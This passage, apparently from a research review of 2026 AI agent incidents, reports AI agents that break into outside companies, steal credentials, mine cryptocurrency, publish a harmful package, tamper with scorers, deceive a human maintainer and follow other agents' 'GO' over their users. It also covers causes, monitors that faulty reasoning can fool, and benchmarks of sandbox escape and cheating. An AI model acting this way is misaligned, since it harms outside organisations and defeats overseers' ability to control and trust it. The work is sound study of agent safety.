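That search also left out a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as severe. The four known incidents involved seven runs in total.

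Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that Claude had believed everything it encountered was simulated, so the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information that the agent had received during the PyPI attack, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the attack, the agent had clearly stated this in its reasoning in about 1% of cases.

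Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. AISI's researchers reached a similar view of the same model in a different test. More reassuringly, when Anthropic inserted a line stating unambiguously that a server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

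AISI found attempts at concealment and coordination between agents, while Anthropic found neither in its four incidents. An agent has more reason to deceive when it needs a person's approval than when it needs only a password, which may explain part of the difference.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. According to a letter to Meta on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and the task was another capture-the-flag test. Shepparton News reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access, and said the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

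Irregular told Reuters that Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault. According to Cyber Daily, the company denied that the incident involved a sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking. The extent of the harm is unclear because the report of altered systems comes from an anonymous source. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved or what happened inside the affected company. Such details often need correcting. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* checked 253 records of agent incidents against more direct sources and found that 76 needed correcting, usually for a number, a date or a model's name.

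Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, before any of the other developers had disclosed an incident. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. The model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, as in Anthropic's case. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system. For the other two, it used credentials it found in a public repository.

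Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). It behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it stopped only after gaining unauthorised access. Raftari cautions that Google has published no technical report, so outsiders cannot check when the model recognised its mistake. Google had reportedly kept the incident private because it judged the companies had suffered no damage.

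An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified the relevant developers in late July, and that the faults behind Google's incident had also led to the incidents at other developers. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are therefore largely evidence of one evaluator's engineering mistake. They provide more varied evidence about models, because three developers had trained the models separately and all of the models attacked real systems when the mistake made those systems reachable.

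### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. In *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, Kanchwala lists models hiding errors, misusing credentials, moving files online and communicating between environments that should have been separate.

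Four more incidents followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

In September the Australian government also opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreated this incident offline and ran agents based on five current models. The agents entered a restricted area of the imitation portal in 14 of 15 sessions, using a login saved in the browser, which took no advanced hacking skills. No agent did so in 30 control sessions without the feature that the researchers blamed.

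### Training runs at Alibaba and DeepSeek

Agents have also exceeded their limits in training, where a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from its scores. In March 2026, news outlets reported on a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba describing an agent that had tried to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. The researchers traced the traffic to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining, although its task called for neither.

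In September, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, described how it runs sandboxes for training and testing, with as many as 380,000 open at once in a single unit of the system, in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that agents searched the platform's logs and internal channels for leftover answers and tried to forge user requests. They also used services meant for downloading software packages to look for published code that already did their task.

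DeepSeek responded by restricting the files and channels that agents could use. One agent then tried to get round the restrictions and damaged a file system so badly that it shut down. Other failures were accidents. In one, an agent in a hacking task crashed its own machine by running its attack commands there instead of on the target. Huang and colleagues give examples rather than rates, so it is unclear how common either kind of failure is. Their examples do show agents searching for answers in everyday training, without the special conditions of a public incident.

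### Two earlier cases

A 2024 incident involving OpenAI's o1 has much in common with those of 2026, although far more capable models have since replaced o1. According to the safety report that OpenAI released with the model, the machine that o1 was supposed to attack in a hacking test had failed to start. While looking for the problem, o1 found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software that managed the test's machines. It used that access to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. The incident stayed within OpenAI's test systems and harmed nobody outside.

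In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Press coverage focused on the email, which was part of the assignment. The model exceeded its instructions afterwards, when it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

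### How the cases compare

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to the way people have lumped these incidents together. He, too, distinguishes between broken, missing and open barriers. The table sorts all the cases this way except OpenAI's later disclosures, which are too varied to fit in one row.

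| Barrier | Case | Out-of-bounds action | How it came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | OpenAI, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Stolen code, credentials and private data |
| Broken | Alibaba, reported March 2026 | Connected to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency | Company firewall | Diverted computing power |
| Broken, as instructed | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Published its method online | The model emailed the researcher after breaking out | None reported |
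| Partly open, then attacked | DeepSeek, reported September 2026 | Hunted for answers and tried to get round new restrictions | DeepSeek's review of agent behaviour | One file system shut down |
| Missing by mistake | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Used the test's management software to get the flag | OpenAI's own testing | None outside the test |
| Missing by mistake | Anthropic, four incidents, 2026 | Broke into outside organisations and published a harmful package | Searches of old transcripts | Stolen credentials, exposed data and deleted records |
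| Missing by mistake | Google, May 2026 | Entered three companies' systems | Irregular says it notified developers in late July | Reportedly no data taken |
| Missing by mistake | Meta, disclosed August 2026 | Broke into another organisation | Irregular says it notified developers in late July | Reported changes to internal systems |
| Open on purpose | AISI, July 2026 | Attempted a supply-chain attack using fake identities | General security monitoring | None found |

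In nearly all of these cases, the agent was still trying to complete its assigned task when it exceeded its limits. Alibaba's agent is the clearest exception, since mining cryptocurrency did not help with its task. Claude Mythos Preview had already finished its assignment when it published its method.

According to Martin, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents: "You just don't test without monitoring." This slightly overstates the problem at AISI, where general monitoring raised the alarm three days after the activity began. Other operators took far longer. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and about two months passed between Gemini's intrusions and Irregular's notice to developers. Outsiders often limited the damage instead. A maintainer rejected the Mythos 5 agent's code, PyPI's security systems removed the harmful package, and Hugging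 Face shut out its intruders.

Late discovery also affects how many cases are known. Anthropic searched its transcripts only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its first search missed an incident. The list of known cases therefore depends on who has looked and how thoroughly, and a developer with no incidents on it may not have searched its records.

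## Why do agents cross limits when nobody has told them to?

The agents in the 2026 cases tried to get passwords, network connections and control of machines that their tasks had never mentioned. Two writers had predicted such behaviour years before anyone could build a system capable of it. Their argument is about goals in general, whereas the 2026 investigations point to specific ways that developers trained and tested their models.

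### Access helps with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess well. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its programmers would not need to give it these aims. The robot can't play chess when it is off, and it plays better with more computing power, so a system that picks actions by their effect on its goal will favour staying on and acquiring more resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

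The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. The second, which he called instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them.

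For an agent that works through a computer, access to other machines is a resource of this kind. An agent that cares only about passing its test will take a forbidden route whenever that route gives it a better chance of passing than the permitted one. If the task is impossible within the limits, even a slight chance of passing by a forbidden route is better. In these cases, an agent stays within its limits only if it also cares about the limits themselves or expects a penalty for crossing them.

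Parts of the Hugging Face attack closely fit instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent seeks access before it has a definite use for it. METR had an AI model classify the motives of a sample of 100 agents that joined in, and the model judged that 66 showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or login details. METR's researchers also found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' old logs might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information that might be useful to the group.

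### Models are not ideal goal-seekers

The main objection is that Omohundro and Bostrom describe an idealised agent with a stable goal and the ability to choose the best means to it. Today's models learn to predict text and then learn from their scores on huge numbers of tasks, and neither stage guarantees a stable goal.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. But the theorem concerns agents that act optimally, and in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that a trained model need not have reward as its goal, because reward in training only strengthens whatever computation came before it.

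It's hard to describe OpenAI's agents as efficient pursuers of a single goal. They overwrote one another's work, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that, though Bostrom had allowed for something similar when he noted that software agents that can easily be copied may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

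The argument can still hold if the agent is not ideal. An agent that tries many routes and keeps those that work will sometimes end up outside its limits, even if its aims are muddled. It may not need to reason about why access is useful. If the model often probed its surroundings before getting a high score in training, then by Turner's own account training will have reinforced probing, and the model will do it out of habit.

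If agents cross limits out of habit, the habit should be strongest in situations that resemble training, and better training should be able to weaken it. If they work out the value of access for themselves, they should be able to do so in unfamiliar situations too, and will do so more reliably as they become more capable. The 2026 records contain signs of both.

### Training rewarded probing and cheating

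In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high grades more likely. If the grade depends only on the result, training strengthens an unauthorised route as much as the intended one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the training records of the models involved and found that this had happened on tasks unrelated to hacking.

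In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to take full control of the machine. It then changed the time directly and received a positive reward.

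Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was only supposed to use a testing tool that fed inputs to the hidden library and compared the outputs. The agent found a flaw in the tool, reached the original and copied it into its answer, which also earned a high reward. In its chain of thought, it asked whether this was allowed and then dropped the question: "allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

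The spreadsheet task of 8 May was ordinary office work, and OpenAI had not meant it to depend on documents the agent could not reach. The agent reasoned for a long time before it turned to the package service. Five days later, an agent with permitted internet access was looking for a missing protein file. It guessed that its exercise had come from Hugging Face and used a user's publicly exposed access token to search the site. Neither case shows that training rewarded a breach, but both show that agents were seeking unauthorised access two months before the July attack, on tasks that did not call for hacking.

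OpenAI then used AI monitors to search the chains of thought for similar behaviour. The rate at which agents probed infrastructure outside their limits rose over part of a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Cheating also increased, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to distinguish cheating from legitimate shortcuts, which it often wants agents to find. It also says it has too many training tasks to make sure that each one can be solved as intended.

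We would expect the rate to rise during training if rewards had taught the behaviour. But a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model finds more openings whether or not it is rewarded for using them. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could train two copies of a model and withhold the rewards for probing from one of them. OpenAI has evidence of the rising rate and of individual cases in which a breach earned a reward. This evidence supports no more than OpenAI's statement that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

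### Tasks that nobody had solved

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives the relative chance that a task came up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Since OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

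This is strong evidence that the task made a difference, because the same models worked on both kinds, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. But part of the gap may arise because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an unsolvable task keeps running and has longer to come across the board. The ratio is also based on counts of tasks rather than agents, so it does not mean that an agent with an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to misbehave.

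Unsolved tasks are also not the same as impossible tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done through the intended weakness, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. That is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only for the flag, so agents could have passed some impossible tasks by a route that the rules did not allow.

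The agent that founded the main message board had a task of this kind. It concluded that the program it was attacking discarded the faulty code's output without using it, so the fault could not lead to the flag. According to METR, agents in this position turned to the package service because ExploitGym's targets are real software, and a stuck agent naturally thinks of downloading another version or looking online for instructions. The package service was the closest thing it had to a way out of the isolated test.

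An impossible task is not a necessary condition, however, as the out-of-bounds runs on solvable tasks at AISI show.

### Persistence and long budgets

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and some ran for days. A person with an impossible task would eventually give up or ask for help. OpenAI had trained the internal research model for persistence, and it gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers can use, to measure the most its models could do.

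The agents that found and used the message board tended to work at the highest levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI sees this as a sign that persistence can make misalignment worse, since agents turned to more questionable methods as they kept working.

A simpler effect would produce much the same result. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of crossing a limit in any given hour, the chance that it crosses at least once is about 10% over ten hours and about 52% over three days. The longer run gives the agent more opportunities without making it more reckless. OpenAI's comparison of effort levels cannot separate this effect from a real change in the agent's behaviour over time. The difference matters to operators because the simpler effect means that short tests will understate the chance of a crossing in a long run, even if the model behaves consistently.

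Many agents also spent days thinking about how the scorer would judge them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. They already had flags that would have passed, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed there was a second check. Habit alone does not explain this well. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, inferred how the scorer should work and planned around it, which looks much more like the deliberate pursuit of means that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

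### Goals taken over from other agents

On the message board, agents that were supposed to work alone began to act on one another's aims. OpenAI describes one agent that paused to consider whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It noted that its instructions concerned the test target and "not external HF". Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its doubts, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

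Agents also deferred to the group against their own interests. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and reasoned, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to keep its word, and its reasoning suggests that it gave in.

OpenAI thinks part of this came from training too. It trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool found other channels. Typically, one agent left a file as a reminder to itself, and another found it and realised there were other agents. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents that had learned to treat messages from other agents as useful instructions would have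 had little reason to distrust the board.

Shared discoveries may have contributed more to the attack than orders did. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The others may have been imitating it, but the discovery had also made the attack much more promising. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined, the AI classifier tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, but only 25 as following an assignment or division of labour and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

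Some agents cited other agents' behavior as a reason in itself to cross a limit. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Sometimes one agent's influence stopped another from crossing a limit. An agent that had gained access to somebody's email login considered writing to the owner of a private dataset under false pretences to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agents rejected this email even though they had little objection to breaking into a company's servers.

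### What experiments have shown about the causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Its evidence for each factor comes from records of what had already happened. The other cases show that none of these factors was necessary for an agent to cross its limits. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, and AISI's agents sometimes crossed limits on solvable tasks. The message board may still have been necessary for an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face.

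Researchers have tested how changing the conditions affects agents' behavior in only a few cases. In one, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and supporting software of a public product. In preliminary experiments, this could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result shows that behavior depends heavily on the setting, but not which part of the setting is responsible, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together.

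In a second experiment, AISI replayed the attack by Mythos 5 and found that a plain prohibition had much more effect than facts from which the model could have inferred it. AISI had left the prohibition out of the original test because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed one.

Prohibitions worked much less well at OpenAI, possibly in part because of their wording. Under ExploitGym's instructions, any route but the intended one would count as a failure. An agent can read that as a description of how the scorer works rather than a limit on what it may do, and many of the agents treated it as a check to get past. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by giving agents the same tasks with differently worded rules.

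Experiments on the internal research model are harder. OpenAI has encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. That is a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it means nobody can rerun the model on solvable tasks, or without a message board, to find out which condition mattered most.

### Did the agents know?

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were acting without authorisation. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but added, "Yet goal solution." METR ran classifiers on between 10 and 30 transcripts and often found such statements. The researchers saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

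A few agents acted on such doubts. One recognised that the others were acting maliciously and stayed out of it. OpenAI quotes another that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." A third had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but continued to explore with other stolen credentials. METR concludes that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

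Agents almost never considered telling a person. METR searched all of its transcripts and found between three and six real examples of an agent considering it and none of an agent trying. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some reported to the message board instead, as though it were the responsible authority.

The evidence on Claude Mythos 5 is less clear, and AISI's first report describes it as "a mixed picture". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test combined a simulated network with real internet access, so an agent could reasonably be unsure where the exercise ended.

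In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 considered planting hidden instructions in a public discussion. It reasoned, "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged", while noting that one of the people in the discussion was real. Claude Opus 5 was more careful in a similar position. It listed evidence for and against the project being part of the test, investigated further, and wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated.

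The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' responses, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers see this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. The pattern is suggestive, but some of it would be expected even without motivated reasoning, because the maintainer was real and a model that concluded this had sound evidence and less need for a bad argument.

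The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. Six of seven models showed it when the researchers asked about harm to real people, but only three, all from Anthropic, showed it clearly when asked whether the maintainer was real. This may be because alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing that explanation would require details of how Anthropic trained the model, which the researchers did not examine.

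In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's operator had wrongly assured it at the start that everything was simulated, and Claude's failure was to keep believing this as the evidence against it grew. OpenAI's agents did not have this excuse, since they had broken through a barrier to get online and many of them recognised that their target was outside the test.

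### How far written reasoning can be trusted

When an agent writes that its user has authorised only the test server, that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next step, so the information is available to it when it acts. If "knowing" means having the relevant fact available and being able to reason with it, some of OpenAI's agents knew they were out of bounds. This does not establish whether they had any experience of knowing it, but judging their conduct does not require settling that question.

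A model's silence about harm is much weaker evidence of what it considered. In the AISI replays, models mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. In the remaining attacks, the model may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. Anthropic found a similar gap between what fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised as real and what the attacking agent had written down.

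Researchers can sometimes look inside a model for awareness of being tested that it does not write in its chain of thought. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. They connected such signs to a definite choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes what the model does. The audit also does not cover the models or tasks in the July incidents.

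A model may give a reason to justify something it was going to do anyway, so its admissions deserve more weight than its excuses. "This is out of scope" made the agent's next step harder to justify, so it is unlikely to be a rationalisation. "This is presumably staged" made the next step easier to justify, and the replays suggest that such statements did not control what Mythos 5 did. Excuses can also mislead a monitor. Citing Anthropic's analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

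METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's analysis of the transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR worries that this made agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. A person can check individual quotations, so this problem is less likely to affect them than claims that agents "often" or "rarely" thought something, especially when those claims are based on as few as 10 transcripts.

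Intent is harder to establish than knowledge. Researchers can test for it better by changing one fact at a time and replaying the run, as AISI did, than by reading the transcript. If an agent intends to deceive a reviewer, it should change its plan when the reviewer changes, and stop trying to deceive when it no longer needs approval. This lets researchers rely on what the agent does rather than on its own account of its reasons.

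### Concealment from the scorer and from people

Some agents in the OpenAI case falsified parts of their own records to mislead the scorer, and many more were interested in doing so. METR's classifier found a clear interest in tampering in at least 20% of the agents it examined. Earlier searches gave a figure of around half, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other forms of interference with the scorer.

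The agents were open about this in their reasoning. They planned to alter the record of their actions but not their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR is not sure why. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their chains of thought, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from this to disregard whether a scorer reads them. If so, their reasoning is better evidence, because an agent that expects no consequences from its reasoning has little reason to disguise it.

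OpenAI's agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, although METR cannot rule out that its searches missed some stronger examples. In one of the few examples it found, an agent considered keeping a method off the message board, partly so that the service it was exploiting would not be fixed. Mythos 5 repeatedly deceived people in AISI's test, but its obstacle was a human maintainer, whereas OpenAI's agents believed theirs was an automated scorer. In both cases, the agents mainly tried to deceive the person or system they thought was preventing them from completing the task.

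## How often does this happen when researchers measure it?

To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many runs went wrong and how many took place. Incident reports rarely include the total number of runs. When an agent breaks into a company, its operator investigates and journalists write about it, but nobody reports that an agent finished its task or gave up. METR estimated that roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share that joined could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 3%.

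Collections of user complaints have the same gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* holds 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. The 3.4% is a share of complaints, not of all runs, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. Nobody has verified the reports.

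Anthropic's first search found this behavior in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because many of those agents may never have had a route to an outside system, so their runs wouldn't show whether they were inclined to use one.

Controlled studies avoid much of this trouble, since the researchers choose the conditions and count every run.

### Capability: escaping when told to

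Marchand and colleagues released their test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. Each of its 18 public tasks puts an agent in a container, a common type of sandbox that shares the core of its host's operating system. The researchers planted a known weakness in each setup, and an agent passes if it reads a flag stored outside the container. The agents are told to escape, so passing doesn't break any rules.

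An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Tasks at the two easiest levels should take under half an hour, and the leading models usually solved them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both had a 40% success rate at level 3, the hardest level that any of the original models solved. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

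GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 27%, lower than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped working before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. A low score on a capability test can therefore partly reflect a model's unwillingness to do the tasks.

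The researchers soon added newer models and gave them 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at the two hardest levels, which is what "saturated" means here. The model still failed in 14 runs, each time after the sandbox had crashed. The paper compares this result with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, but that figure counts single runs on the smaller budget, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

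SandboxEscapeBench contains only known weaknesses, and nobody monitors the agents while they work. Its results cannot measure how likely an agent is to escape a well-maintained sandbox or to find a zero-day as OpenAI's agents did.

### Propensity: ordinary work

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a simulated office with working imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Of the 44 tasks, 24 gave the agent a chance to do harm. A violation was a harmful action that was difficult to reverse, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider, deleting protected emails or letting a stranger edit a private file. A program compared the office's databases before and after each run, so the score did not depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.

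The researchers ran six models with and without a prompt containing five general safety rules, one of which forbade leaking confidential information. Even with this prompt and full instructions for using the software, agents took unsafe actions at rates of 7% to 33%, depending on the model and the software that ran it. They completed 39% to 64% of the tasks that had no safety element, and the models that completed more of them were not consistently safer or more dangerous.

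Many of these violations differ from those in the July incidents. Some tasks tested whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in a document or a message from an impostor. An agent that did so obeyed the wrong person rather than overreaching in pursuit of its goal. The rates therefore combine gullibility, carelessness and overreach. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a narrower measure, with rates of up to 17.1% for benign actions outside the scope of the user's request.

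The most recent measurements are from December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker covers 20 models on a test of cheating in ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

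| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, though its behavior would worry an operator whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how clearly each agent was told its limits.

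### Propensity: hacking tests

Most of the 2026 incidents happened during hacking tests, where the task involves breaking into systems and the limits are easier to blur. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines a violation as an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action an agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. Every task had a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor then read each run's reasoning and actions.

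Every model attempted to cheat in some of its runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI counts both successful and failed attempts, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

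How much cheating a study finds depends heavily on its definition. The US standards institute NIST doesn't limit cheating to breaking explicit rules in the prompt, so an agent can cheat without being told of any limit. NIST also cautions that its figures show what its tool detected, not how a model behaves in absolute terms. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a widely used set of hacking tasks. The paper's own study of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks found a rate of 33.0% when the prompt did not mention cheating. It counted looking up a published solution as cheating, though many people would regard that as ordinary research if nobody had ruled it out.

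Kouremetis then gave the models a list of prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but the study's 1,518 runs included only one for each combination of model, task and prompt. That gives 23 runs per model and prompt, so a small rise could easily be chance.

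AISI found a similar effect for more serious behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built simulations modelled on the institute's July incident. The agent faced a hacking task on which every earlier attempt had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. Other AI models simulated the outside world, and the researchers counted how often the agent tried to slip harmful code into an uninvolved programmer's project.

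GPT-6 Astra did so in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. The older GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour, GPT-6 Astra did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. An operator who leaves agents unattended with a similar automatic reply is in effect approving requests that nobody has read.

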